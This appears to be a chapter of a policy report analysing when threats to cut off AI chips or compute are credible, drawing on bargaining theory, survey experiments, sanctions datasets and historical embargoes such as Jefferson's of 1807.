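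In Fearon's general model of military crises, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon found puzzling because real leaders sometimes do.

Reducible costs combine the two effects. Suppose the enforcer can spend 40 on a stockpile that would reduce its losses from a cut-off by 40. Even an indifferent enforcer would follow through once it had the stockpile, but it wouldn't buy one, because compliance is worth only 20 to it. Others can therefore also infer from the purchase that the enforcer is resolved.

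Overdoing this can make the enforcer prefer a violation to compliance. If the resolved enforcer spent 60 on a stockpile and recovered all of it in a cut-off, it would end up with 40 if the target complied and 50 if it didn't. The target would then have reason to fear that the enforcer might invent a violation. A refundable deposit avoids the problem if the enforcer also gets it back when the target complies.

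### Taking the decision away from the enforcer

A threat can also be credible without revealing anything about the enforcer's preferences, if the enforcer no longer fully controls whether the cut-off happens. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how the United States could threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) discusses five tools Schelling described: brinkmanship, alliance treaties, small "tripwire" forces stationed abroad, leaders who seem mad, and automatic retaliation.

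In brinkmanship, the enforcer threatens a step that might lead to disaster, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. The worked example from the bargaining models shows why this can help. A full cut-off cost the enforcer 50 and was worth only 35 to it, so the target could ignore the threat. If the enforcer instead takes a step that creates a 40% chance of a cut-off it can no longer stop, perhaps by setting off a trade dispute that neither side fully controls, its expected cost falls to 20. The expected gain from renewed compliance also falls, from 20 to 8, but the enforcer keeps the 10 in reputation and still avoids the back-down cost of 5. The step is therefore worth 23 to the enforcer, more than its expected cost, so the enforcer would take it. The target complies because its expected harm of 40 exceeds the 30 it would gain by breaking the rule.

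This depends on the enforcer getting full credit for running a risk. If a 40% risk earned only 40% of the reputation, the total would drop to 17 and the threat would fail.

Delegation is a less alarming option. A government that cares little about a rule can leave enforcement to an agency that cares a great deal, just as governments leave interest rates to central banks that dislike inflation more than politicians do. In the example with two kinds of enforcer, an indifferent government could appoint an agency that valued compliance at 100 and would therefore act. A court can do the same job if the law obliges it to order a cut-off once it finds a violation. The strength of either arrangement depends on how hard it is to overrule, because a government can dismiss the agency's head or amend the law. Courts may also be too slow to stop a training run.

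An automatic trigger removes more discretion. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite the "snapback" provision in the Security Council resolution that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any participant notified the Council of significant non-performance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The veto, which normally lets a permanent member block sanctions, would then let it block their continued suspension.

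Automatic triggers also fire by mistake. Suppose 95 of 100 developers obey a rule and 5 break it, and an automatic system catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it will cut off 4.5 violators and 4.75 innocent developers. The more developers obey the rule, the larger the innocent share of those cut off. Human review would reduce these errors but bring back the discretion the trigger was supposed to remove. Patell and Guest see the same trade-off in a power to halt a punishment, which guards against false alarms but gives a powerful state a way to escape punishment.

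Reiter argues that governments have mostly refused to tie their hands in matters of war. Every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets members stay out of a war without violating the treaty. No state has given a computer the authority to start a war, not even the Soviet Union with its "Perimeter" system, which is often described as a doomsday machine. Leaders want to be able to avoid the wrong war, so they prefer to sink costs, which adds credibility without limiting their choices.

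That is the opposite of Fearon's advice. The disagreement is partly about how much leaders value flexibility. In the simple model above, the enforcer knows all its payoffs when it ties its hands, so it has little reason to want a way out. A government that can't foresee the circumstances will give something up to have one. Reiter limits the argument to commitments to go to war and expects actors to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility does less harm. A mistaken chip cut-off would be expensive, but the enforcer could usually reverse it, so governments might accept tighter commitments on chips than in their alliances, though they would probably still insist on waivers.

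### Reputation across many targets

An enforcer that deals with many targets may punish one to deter the rest. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed a problem with this reasoning when the number of targets is known. He imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. A price war in one town would hurt both the chain and the competitor, but it might frighten off competitors elsewhere. In the 20th town, however, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it doesn't fight. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but found deterrence more convincing as practical advice, which is why the problem is called the chain-store paradox.

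In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved it by adding a little uncertainty. Suppose each target thinks there is a small chance that the enforcer always enforces, whatever the cost. An ordinary enforcer then has a reason to imitate that type, because backing down even once would give it away. Let *b* be the target's gain from a violation as a fraction of the harm a cut-off would do it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a target that has *n* − 1 others behind it in the queue obeys if it puts the chance of facing a relentless enforcer above *b* to the power *n*. (This holds if each obedient target is worth more to the enforcer than one cut-off costs it.)

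With *b* at 0.5 and a suspicion of 1%, a target obeys if at least six others come after it. In a line of 20 targets, the first 14 obey and the 15th is the first to test the enforcer. A small doubt can therefore sustain a long period of compliance without any cut-offs.

Deterrence is much harder when targets have more to gain. If *b* is 0.9, even the first of the 20 targets will test the enforcer unless it thinks the chance that the enforcer is relentless is more than 12%. Advanced AI may be closer to this case, since few companies can train the largest models and each may expect to gain a great deal from a forbidden run.

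For reputation to carry over from one case to the next, other targets must also learn about a cut-off and consider their own situation comparable. China would learn little from the expulsion of a small cloud customer about whether Washington would give up billions in chip sales. And if governments came to believe that a single training run could decide the contest, the enforcer would be like Selten's chain store in its last town, with no later challengers to deter.

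In laboratory versions of these games, people build reputations at a cost. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988) had students play an eight-round lending game in which some borrowers profited by defaulting and others did not. Borrowers who stood to gain from default usually repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory fit their behaviour well only when Camerer and Weigelt assumed lenders expected that about 17% of these borrowers would repay anyway. Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin (1994) ran a chain-store game in which fighting was profitable for only some of the incumbents. With experience, the others learned to fight early entrants too.

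Some people will also pay to punish when they have no reputation to gain. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), 240 students in groups of four decided how much of their own money to put into a project that benefited the whole group. They could then pay one unit to take three from another member. No two people met twice, so a punisher could not benefit from the offender's better behaviour later. Still, 84% punished somebody at least once, and contributions were far higher when punishment was possible.

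If officials or voters feel the same anger at a rule-breaker, they may support a cut-off that is against their narrow material interest. But the students paid small sums to impose losses three times as large, and each decided alone. A chip company's managers answer to shareholders, and the company's lost sales may be closer in size to the harm it does to the target. Anger can also work in the target's favour. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that participants in some cities often punished people who had contributed more than the punishers had, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment.

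### Experiments on costly threats

Quek tested the four signalling mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2017. All read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

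| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did. Respondents knew that X could have paid more and may have seen a small payment as half-hearted. A high cost made the threat significantly more credible than a costless one for every mechanism except installment costs. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels, perhaps because people expect a country to want its money back.

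The advantage of reducible costs may be smaller than it appears. The threats that cost X nothing should all have been equally credible, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each version must have affected the answers. The tied-hands version, for instance, explicitly mentioned that X might not carry out its threat. Reducible costs started from the lowest rating and so had the most room to rise. At the high cost, their rating was almost the same as that of tied hands (4.95 against 4.91).

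Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, used games in which participants sent and received threats with money at stake, rather than rating a stranger's threat. Those randomly given a stronger motive to fight were more likely to pay to back their threats, so payment did indicate a stronger motive. But recipients were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A free threat deterred 51% of an online sample and 56% of a sample at MIT. The payment was only 2 on a 10-point scale, so the games did not test responses to a large payment.

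Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found nearly the reverse with promises. Recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken more effort to make, although the people who made such promises were not significantly more trustworthy. Yet when asked directly, recipients didn't believe that promises requiring more effort were more reliable. Together, the two results fit poorly with the theory, which assumes that receivers work out who would be willing to make the sacrifice. A target may therefore not draw the intended conclusion from a modest sacrifice by the enforcer, such as a brief halt in chip sales.

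### What voters punish

Tying hands in public works only if somebody punishes a leader who backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost, which is one kind of back-down cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) gave the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. In survey experiments with American adults, some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read about one who threatened to intervene and then didn't. The empty threat raised disapproval by about 16 percentage points, from roughly a third of respondents to a half. The increase was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating.

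Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objects that this comparison leaves out what a leader would lose by going to war. A leader who would lose 16 points by backing down will still back down if going to war would lose them 25. The same objection applies to cut-offs, where carrying out the threat may eliminate jobs at chip companies or provoke Chinese retaliation against American manufacturers.

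Voters sometimes say they would accept such costs. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of Americans would support a ban on Russian oil even if it meant higher petrol prices. But the pollsters asked everyone the same question, without specifying how much prices would rise. A proper test would randomly vary the price increase and the chance that the sanctions would work, and measure how support changed. People who haven't yet paid the higher prices may also overstate how long they would tolerate them.

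Chips differ from oil in ways that could make a threat to cut off supply more or less credible. Few voters buy AI processors, so a cut-off would cause them less visible pain than a rise in fuel prices. Voters would probably also pay less attention if the government quietly failed to impose one. Suppliers would notice, but they would mostly be relieved.

A coercive threat has to come with a promise of continued supply if the target complies, and audience costs may do less to make that promise believable than they do for the threat. An experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues, published in 2015, found that the public disapproves of leaders who break their word, whether they abandon a threat or enter a conflict they had promised to avoid. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and confirmed only the first result. Citizens punished leaders who backed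 out of a military commitment, but they were no less supportive of one who had promised to stay out and then joined in. If the pattern extends to trade, public promises can help a government make a threat believable but do little to assure the target that it will keep receiving chips if it complies.

An audience cost has an effect only if the target also expects it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a foreign country that either threatened an American military base or made no threat, and did nothing in either case. They expected the foreign leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was about the same for a democracy (27.1 points) as for a dictatorship (30.0). A threat raised the share who thought an attack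 likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

So ordinary people seem to understand that foreign leaders are penalised for backing down. The experiment can't show that this is why they believed the threat, because a threat also reveals what a country wants. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, however, studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs mattered much in any of them. Takei and colleagues respond that the selection effect could hide the influence of audience costs.

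It is uncertain whether any of this applies to governments. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer asked members of Israel's parliament similar questions about signals, and their answers resembled those of the general public. This suggests that the basic psychology is similar, but the legislators answered a questionnaire alone, whereas a cabinet has intelligence reports and years of experience with the other side. Yarhi-Milo has also found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs about an adversary than on its signals.

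The tasks differ from real disputes too. Quek told respondents exactly what a signal cost, whereas Beijing would have to estimate what a chip ban cost Washington. Nearly all the survey scenarios involve military force, and voters may not be as indignant about an unenforced cloud rule. The experiments are better evidence on which kinds of signal people notice than on how much credibility a government would gain, so the 16 points in Tomz's experiment shouldn't be used in a credibility calculation as the cost of failing to enforce a limit on AI training.

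### When governments and stakes change

Even a signal that works when the enforcer sends it may stop working later. Patell and Guest examine this problem in a different setting, asking how the United States could persuade rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first. Two difficulties they identify also apply to cut-offs.

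Patell and Guest describe a "type shift problem". Signalling models usually assume that a state's preferences are fixed, but elections replace governments and officials change their minds. In Patell and Guest's model, even if a signal has proved that a state is restrained today, its rival holds off only if the chance that the state later stops being restrained is no more than the rival's loss from attacking divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 20 and 100, a risk above 20% is enough to provoke an attack.

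The danger for a cut-off is that an indifferent government will replace a resolved one. The narrow cut-off in the earlier worked example would do the target 40 of harm, and the target would gain 30 by breaking the rule. The target therefore does better to break the rule if it thinks the chance that the next government will drop the policy is above 25%. If the threatened harm were 100, that chance would have to be above 70%. So mild sanctions, which are attractive because they cost the enforcer little, are also more vulnerable to political change.

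The other difficulty is the power shift problem, in which a state's gain from breaking a commitment grows larger than the penalty for breaking it. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty restrains an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as that gain. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a penalty that looks prohibitive today could become trivial. A state that came to dominate the others might also stop caring what they thought of it.

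Much less dramatic growth could undo a commitment to enforce. Suppose a government ties its hands with a penalty that raises its cost of backing down from 5 to 25. In the worked example, that raises the value of following through from 35 to 55, just above the cut-off's cost of 50. If the AI industry then doubles in size, and the cut-off's cost and the value of compliance double with it, the value of following through rises only to 75 while the cost rises to 100. The threat is no longer credible, even though nobody has changed their mind. A penalty set as a share of chip sales would hold up better than a fixed sum.

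Patell and Guest also show why sunk costs are a poor way to promise restraint. Suppose a rival will attack unless the United States sends a convincing signal of restraint, and that the United States would lose 20 in the attack. A restrained government would spend at most 20 on the signal. An aggressive government would spend up to 70 if it also expected to gain 50 from dominating the rival later. Any signal too expensive for the aggressive government is therefore too expensive for the restrained one as well. Sunk costs worked in the earlier example of a threat because the resolved enforcer had more to gain from being believed than the bluffer did, whereas here the aggressive government has more to gain.

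An expensive gesture of goodwill may not show that an enforcer will keep its promise to supply a compliant target. A government that secretly planned to cut the target off at a critical moment might value the target's trust more than an honest supplier would, because trust would keep the target dependent on imported chips. That government would be at least as willing to pay for the gesture, so the target would learn little from it.

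Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals, because they create material incentives that don't rely on voters' disapproval. One of their ideas is to hold AI chips in escrow, with a third party that returns or keeps them depending on what the owner does. The United States could place a large number of chips in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the owner can still use the chips, the arrangement can last indefinitely, so no one has to decide when to return a deposit.

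A chip supplier could adapt this to promise continued supply. It would store chips in a neutral country, which would release them to the target if the supplier cut the target off without a proven violation. The supplier would have to add to the stock as chips improved and the target's needs grew. The neutral country's threat to release the chips would also have to be credible, since carrying it out would mean defying the supplier's government.

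## Statistical studies of sanctions threats

Since 1945, governments have threatened one another with the loss of trade, aid or finance well over a thousand times. Political scientists have collected these episodes into datasets that they can use to test some predictions of the bargaining models. The useful questions for compute are whether threats work better than sanctions already in force, whether a high cost to the enforcer makes success less likely, and whether backing down once weakens later threats.

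### What counts as a case

For many years, most of this research relied on a collection of sanctions episodes compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1990 edition covered 116 episodes, and the enforcer imposed sanctions in all but five. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the enforcer got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. They also graded the cost to the enforcer on a four-point scale, from a net gain to a major loss.

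A dataset that covers only imposed sanctions leaves out nearly every threat that worked. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a dataset designed to include those threats, usually called TIES. It has 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed economic restrictions to change another country's policy. They imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The United States was the main enforcer in 48% of all cases. Coders, working mostly from news archives, graded the expected cost to each side's economy as minor, major or severe.

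TIES excludes restrictions that come without a demand, so a policy of pure denial would not appear in it. It also omits most of the effect of standing laws. If a law threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear weapon, TIES includes a case only for each country that breaks it. Morgan and colleagues had good reason to do this, since counting every law-abiding country as a success would greatly exaggerate what threats achieve. But a rule that cut off compute from anyone who trained a forbidden model would be a standing threat of this kind. If it deterred nine of every ten would-be violators, TIES would include a case only for the one who trained the model anyway.

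Two newer datasets cover later years. EUSANCT records threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United Nations and the United States from 1989 to 2015, and uses Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's measure of success. The Global Sanctions Data Base first appeared in 2020 with 729 sanctions imposed since 1950, and its compilers have extended it. It measures success largely by official statements and leaves out threats that never led to sanctions. TIES stops in 2005 because Morgan and colleagues found that information on later cases was patchy and that many had not ended. Most of the results below come from TIES, so they rest on cases from well over a decade before the American chip controls on China.

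### Success rates from 4% to 56%

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 34% of their 116 episodes as successes. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same episodes and accepted only about 4% as successes. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and no explanation for the concession was more credible than the sanctions. Of about 40 claimed successes, he kept five. He attributed 18 to the use of force, found no evidence of the demanded concession in eight, did not regard six as economic sanctions, and thought three were impossible to judge.

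Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace military force, whereas the original study had tested whether they helped. Pape's test is closer to the problem of a verification regime whose only penalty is a chip cut-off. The original study's looser test suits a government that would combine a cut-off with tariffs and diplomacy.

The success rate in TIES also depends heavily on definitions, as the figures from Morgan and colleagues show.

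| Definition of success | All 1,412 cases | The 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 27% | 38% |
| Coders judge that the enforcer achieved more of its aims than the target did | 32% | 44% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% | 56% |

In a settlement, the enforcer usually gives something up too. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, in which a government may have much less at stake than in a dispute over its most advanced AI.

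These definitions all measure coercion, so a cut-off that worked purely by denial would usually count as a failure. Hovi and colleagues cite George Lopez and David Cortright's argument that sanctions on Iraq worked this way, depriving Saddam Hussein of the money and materials to rebuild his weapons programmes, although he never willingly complied.

### Threats compared with imposed sanctions

Drezner studied American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, and found a considerably higher success rate in disputes that ended at the threat stage than in those that reached sanctions. The evidence from TIES is less clear. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) followed 625 recorded threats to their conclusion and counted only full or partial concessions as successes.

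| Outcome | Number | Share of threats |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in to the threat | 134 | 21% |
| The target did not give in, and the enforcer imposed nothing | 206 | 33% |
| The enforcer imposed sanctions, and the target then gave in | 93 | 15% |
| The enforcer imposed sanctions, and the target did not give in | 192 | 31% |

Threats succeeded 21% of the time, while imposed sanctions succeeded in 93 of 285 cases, or 33%. Drezner instead grouped disputes by the stage at which they ended. By that method, 134 of the 340 disputes here that ended without sanctions were successes, or 39%, slightly above the rate for imposed sanctions. This favors threats, because a dispute in which the target gives in immediately can't go on to the next stage.

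An enforcer deciding whether to make a threat would care more about its overall chance of getting a concession, before or after imposing sanctions, which was 227 in 625, or 36%. Of those concessions, 59% came before any sanctions, so a dataset of imposed sanctions would have missed most of them. This selection effect is smaller than in the invented example of 100 disputes, where nearly nine in ten successes came before sanctions, but TIES leaves out most of the compliance that standing laws produce.

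Morgan and Kobayashi also tried to correct for selection by estimating the enforcer's decision to impose sanctions jointly with the target's response. They found a correlation of about −1 between the unmeasured causes of the enforcer's decision and those of the target's response. Taken literally, this means that the unmeasured causes that lead enforcers to act also lead targets to resist, as the selection effect predicts. However, a correlation this extreme often means that the statistical model can't separate the two decisions, so it would be unwise to rely on the figure.

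The data also omit many private threats. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of TIES covering 1971 to 2000. Coders had found no prior threat in 178 of its 510 cases of imposed sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi think the enforcer probably made a private threat in many of these cases. Private threats that worked, or that the enforcer quietly dropped, leave no trace. Leaving out the successes makes threats look weaker than they are, leaving out the dropped threats makes them look stronger, and nobody knows which group is larger.

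### Why some threats succeed

A 2021 study in *International Interactions* used 556 cases of publicly threatened sanctions from the TIES dataset to compare three explanations for success: the harm the target expects, how well the target can judge the enforcer's resolve, and the enforcer's audience costs.

Expected harm had by far the clearest effect. Among disputes that ended at the threat stage, each step up the scale from minor to major to severe multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9. A threat with a 25% chance of success at one level would have about a 66% chance at the next. Success included negotiated settlements. Because the enforcer never imposed sanctions in these disputes, the estimate mainly compares targets that yielded with targets that waited until the enforcer gave up.

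The researchers measured the target's knowledge of the enforcer by how closely alliances linked the two countries, and audience costs by how democratic the enforcer was. Neither measure significantly predicted whether a threat would succeed. However, threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries were closely linked or the enforcer was democratic, and the researchers took this as support for both mechanisms.

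Morgan and Kobayashi's regressions cast doubt on that reading for democracy. In their data, threats by democracies were no more successful than other threats, but sanctions imposed by democracies were less successful than other sanctions. The relative advantage of democracies' threats could therefore come entirely from the weakness of their sanctions, even if audience costs add nothing to the threats.

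Bapat and colleagues tested 18 factors that earlier research had linked to success, running a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution predicted success in nearly every regression, for both threats and imposed sanctions. Threats to restrict exports, which include threats to cut off chips, tended to succeed less often than other threats, although this result was statistically significant in only about half of the regressions.

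The finding on institutions is encouraging for plans to enforce AI rules jointly. Morgan and colleagues likewise report that sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by a single country. But governments may find it easier to form coalitions behind modest or widely accepted demands, which targets would be more willing to meet anyway.

### The enforcer's own costs

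Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott listed modest costs to the enforcer among the conditions for successful sanctions. They reached their list mostly by comparing success with one factor at a time. Hovi and colleagues note that a regression in the 1985 edition considered 18 factors together, and that neither of the two that clearly mattered was on the list. Among the later studies that Bapat and colleagues review, one found that higher enforcement costs reduced success, another found that they increased it, and others found no relationship.

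In Bapat and colleagues' regressions across all cases, the estimated effect of the enforcer's cost on success was positive about as often as it was negative, and usually not statistically significant. They conclude that the cost has no systematic effect, and that earlier findings in either direction probably depended on which other factors the researchers had included.

Morgan and Kobayashi's estimates for threats alone fit the simple credibility argument better. They put the chance of success for a threat outside the main security disputes at about 23% if sanctions would cost the enforcer little, but only about 8% if the cost would be major or severe. When Morgan and Kobayashi added controls for trade, alliances and democracy, they lost nearly a third of the cases to missing data. The estimated effect hardly changed but was no longer statistically significant.

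The 8% success rate is based on very few cases. The published standard errors suggest that only about 40 of the 625 threats would have been costly to the enforcer, and that about three of those succeeded. Three more successes would have doubled the rate. With so few costly threats, Bapat and colleagues' failure to find a consistent effect is weak evidence that cost doesn't matter. The estimates give some support to the view that costs to the enforcer weaken threats, but they can't show by how much.

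For sanctions already under way, some models, including Langlois and Langlois's, instead predict that targets yield more often when the enforcer's costs are high. Morgan and Kobayashi found no evidence of this. Most of their estimates for imposed sanctions were negative, including the only statistically significant one.

None of these results directly tests whether high costs make enforcers back down, which is the step that credibility depends on. Morgan and Kobayashi's regressions for the decision to impose sanctions omit the coded cost to the enforcer but include a rough substitute, the enforcer's trade with the target as a share of its national output. Enforcers that traded more with the target were somewhat less likely to follow through, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

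The coding of costs also suits chips poorly. TIES measures damage to the enforcer's whole economy, so a chip ban that cost American suppliers $30 billion a year in sales, about a thousandth of national output, might count as minor, even though the loss would fall on a few large companies that can lobby against enforcement. A retaliatory rare-earth embargo could raise the cost to major or severe, but a three-level scale can't separate costs a government would tolerate from those that would force it to retreat.

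### Do the two sides respond to each other?

Morgan and Kobayashi measured the effect of cost as part of a test of a bargaining model that Morgan had developed with Anne Miers in 1999. In the model, the enforcer doesn't know whether its target is weak or tough. A weak target sometimes resists in the hope of passing for tough, and the enforcer sometimes imposes sanctions to discourage this. How often each side does so depends on what the other stands to gain and lose.

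Bargaining theory predicts that enforcers will impose sanctions less often when the sanctions would hurt the target badly, because a target that resists such a threat is probably tough. Morgan and Kobayashi found the opposite. Their estimates imply that enforcers followed through on about 55% of failed threats when the expected harm to the target was minor, and about 66% when it was greater. None of the six predictions they tested held up reliably. They conclude that the two governments seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way that bargaining theory expects.

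One of the failures may result from how the issues were coded. The model predicts that threats succeed more often when the issue matters more to the enforcer, but threats over such issues succeeded less often. Morgan and Kobayashi treated an issue as important to the enforcer if it concerned military action, territory or arms supplies. All three are also on their list of issues important to the target, and the regression doesn't adjust for that. Targets may have resisted because they cared about these issues too. The same would be likely in a dispute over a frontier AI model.

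Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that the theory is wrong about what sanctions cost. Governments don't trade with each other directly, so a sanction is a law requiring companies to stop trading. Some companies evade it, and the rest find new partners or close. The cost is mostly a one-time cost of adjustment, and once companies have paid it, the target gains little by giving in. A target might also resist a threat it expects the enforcer to carry out, because it wants to see whether officials will enforce the law strictly.

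That would help explain the 93 targets in TIES that gave in only after sanctions began. If Hovi and colleagues are right that imposed sanctions work only on targets that have misjudged something, about a third of sanctioned targets had made such a mistake. Targets can easily misjudge in advance how strictly sanctions will be enforced.

How far the adjustment argument applies to compute depends on the available substitutes. A company that loses its cloud account may pay once to move to another provider. A developer that can't obtain equally good chips anywhere continues to face slower training and higher electricity bills, so it still has a reason to settle. Over time, the target could adjust by developing a domestic chip industry, and an offer to resume sales would then be worth much less.

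Even if the target eventually yields, it may do so too late. Half of the TIES cases with a known end date lasted more than a year, and a quarter lasted more than 2.7 years. A developer could finish a training run of a few months well before a typical dispute ended.

### After an enforcer backs down

In *Sending a Message* (2013), Peterson studied American sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000 to test whether targets considered how the United States had recently responded when a different target resisted. Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions.

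Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, also found that an enforcer's record of carrying out threats affects whether its later threats succeed. Kleinberg opens with the example of the United States, which repeatedly threatened in the 1990s to end China's normal trade terms over human rights but never did so.

Another possible explanation, besides reputation, is that the circumstances that made a government back down once, such as a weak economy or a divided Congress, are still there when it makes its next threat. A target that sees those circumstances could ignore the threat without knowing about the earlier retreat. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), a study of military crises, the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders judge an opponent by its present power and interests, and pay little attention to its past behaviour. A recent retreat is a bad sign for the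 next threat under either explanation, but if Press is right, an enforcer gains little by carrying out a costly cut-off merely to protect its reputation.

Enforcers also often retreat. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, they imposed nothing in 206 (42%) of the 491 cases in which the target did not give in to the threat. Some of these disputes ended in negotiated settlements, and TIES includes threats by individual legislators, who often can't impose sanctions themselves. Even so, cost alone can't explain so many unfulfilled threats, because few of them would have been expensive to carry out.

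### Too cheap to signal resolve

Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, tested whether imposed sanctions work as costly signals. They assumed that governments play a particular signalling game and estimated the payoffs that best fit the governments' recorded behaviour. They conclude that imposing sanctions costs an enforcer too little for a target to tell whether it is resolute or bluffing. Targets rarely changed their view of the enforcer after it imposed sanctions, and changed it much less than after a military challenge.

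The estimate is reliable only if governments act much as the players do in the game-theoretic model behind it, and Morgan and Kobayashi's results are a reason to doubt that they do. Still, it is plausible that most sanctions cost the enforcer little. Mertens points out in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* that suspending foreign aid even saves the enforcer money. Enforcers also tend to choose targets that can't retaliate strongly. Mertens finds that only 21% of sanctions come from countries or coalitions with fewer material resources than the target, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to retaliation.

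Whang and Kim's finding that low costs to the enforcer are the problem is compatible with the claim that self-harm destroys credibility, because the finding concerns sanctions that enforcers have carried out, whereas the claim concerns threats. A threat of a broad chip cut-off against China would be hard to believe, but carrying it out would reveal far more about American resolve than the typical sanction in these datasets. Predictions of how a target would respond rest largely on theory, because so few of the recorded cases were expensive for the enforcer.

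Cheap sanctions may also explain why Peterson found clearer evidence that backing down hurts a government's credibility than that following through helps it. Later targets learn little about a government's resolve when it accepts a small cost, but more when it refuses to. By this reasoning, a government that visibly lets a cloud company off for a late inspection report could make its threat of a broad chip ban against China harder to believe.

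## Historical cases in which sanctions hurt the country imposing them

Few of the threats in the statistical datasets would have cost the enforcer much, so the best evidence on costly ones comes from individual cases. In the five below, the enforcer visibly damaged its own side. The United States mainly gave up customers in 1807, 1980 and 1982, as it would in a chip cut-off. It gave up supplies when it sanctioned the aluminium producer Rusal in 2018, as Europe did when it acted against Russian energy from 2022. These last two cases are closer to what would happen if China answered a chip cut-off by withholding rare earths.

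### The embargo of 1807

During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy stopped American merchant ships, seized cargo and forced sailors into its service. France did much the same on a smaller scale. President Thomas Jefferson wanted both countries to leave neutral shipping alone. In December 1807, at his request, Congress barred American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States.

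Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, reports that under the US trade embargo of 1807–09, exports of American goods fell from $48.7 million in 1807 to $9.4 million in 1808, and imports for domestic use fell from $85.1 million to $45.1 million. Prices of the main export crops fell by 27% within six months, and import prices eventually rose by about a third.

Irwin uses these price changes to estimate what the embargo cost the country. At embargo prices, Americans' 1807 imports would have cost $113 million, while their exports and shipping services would have earned only $66 million. Irwin deducts about $14 million from this $47 million gap, mostly for customs duties on goods that still arrived and people's ability to switch to other products. That leaves $33 million, about 5% of national product. Esposito (2020), in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky*, uses a different trade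 model and estimates the loss at 2.8% to 8.1% of real income.

The federal government was poorly placed to compensate anyone because it depended on customs duties, which fell from $17.0 million to $7.7 million. Some manufacturers around Philadelphia gained from the lack of foreign competition, but merchants in New England and farmers in the mid-Atlantic states lost heavily. All 19 New England members of Jefferson's party who voted on the embargo in 1807 supported it. In February 1809, 13 of the 14 who voted opposed keeping it, and the full House rejected it 82 to 33.

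Southern members split evenly, 18 to 18, although the South grew the main export crops. Irwin mentions several possible reasons, including that these crops did not spoil and that many Southerners hated Britain. Support for the embargo therefore depended on more than who lost money.

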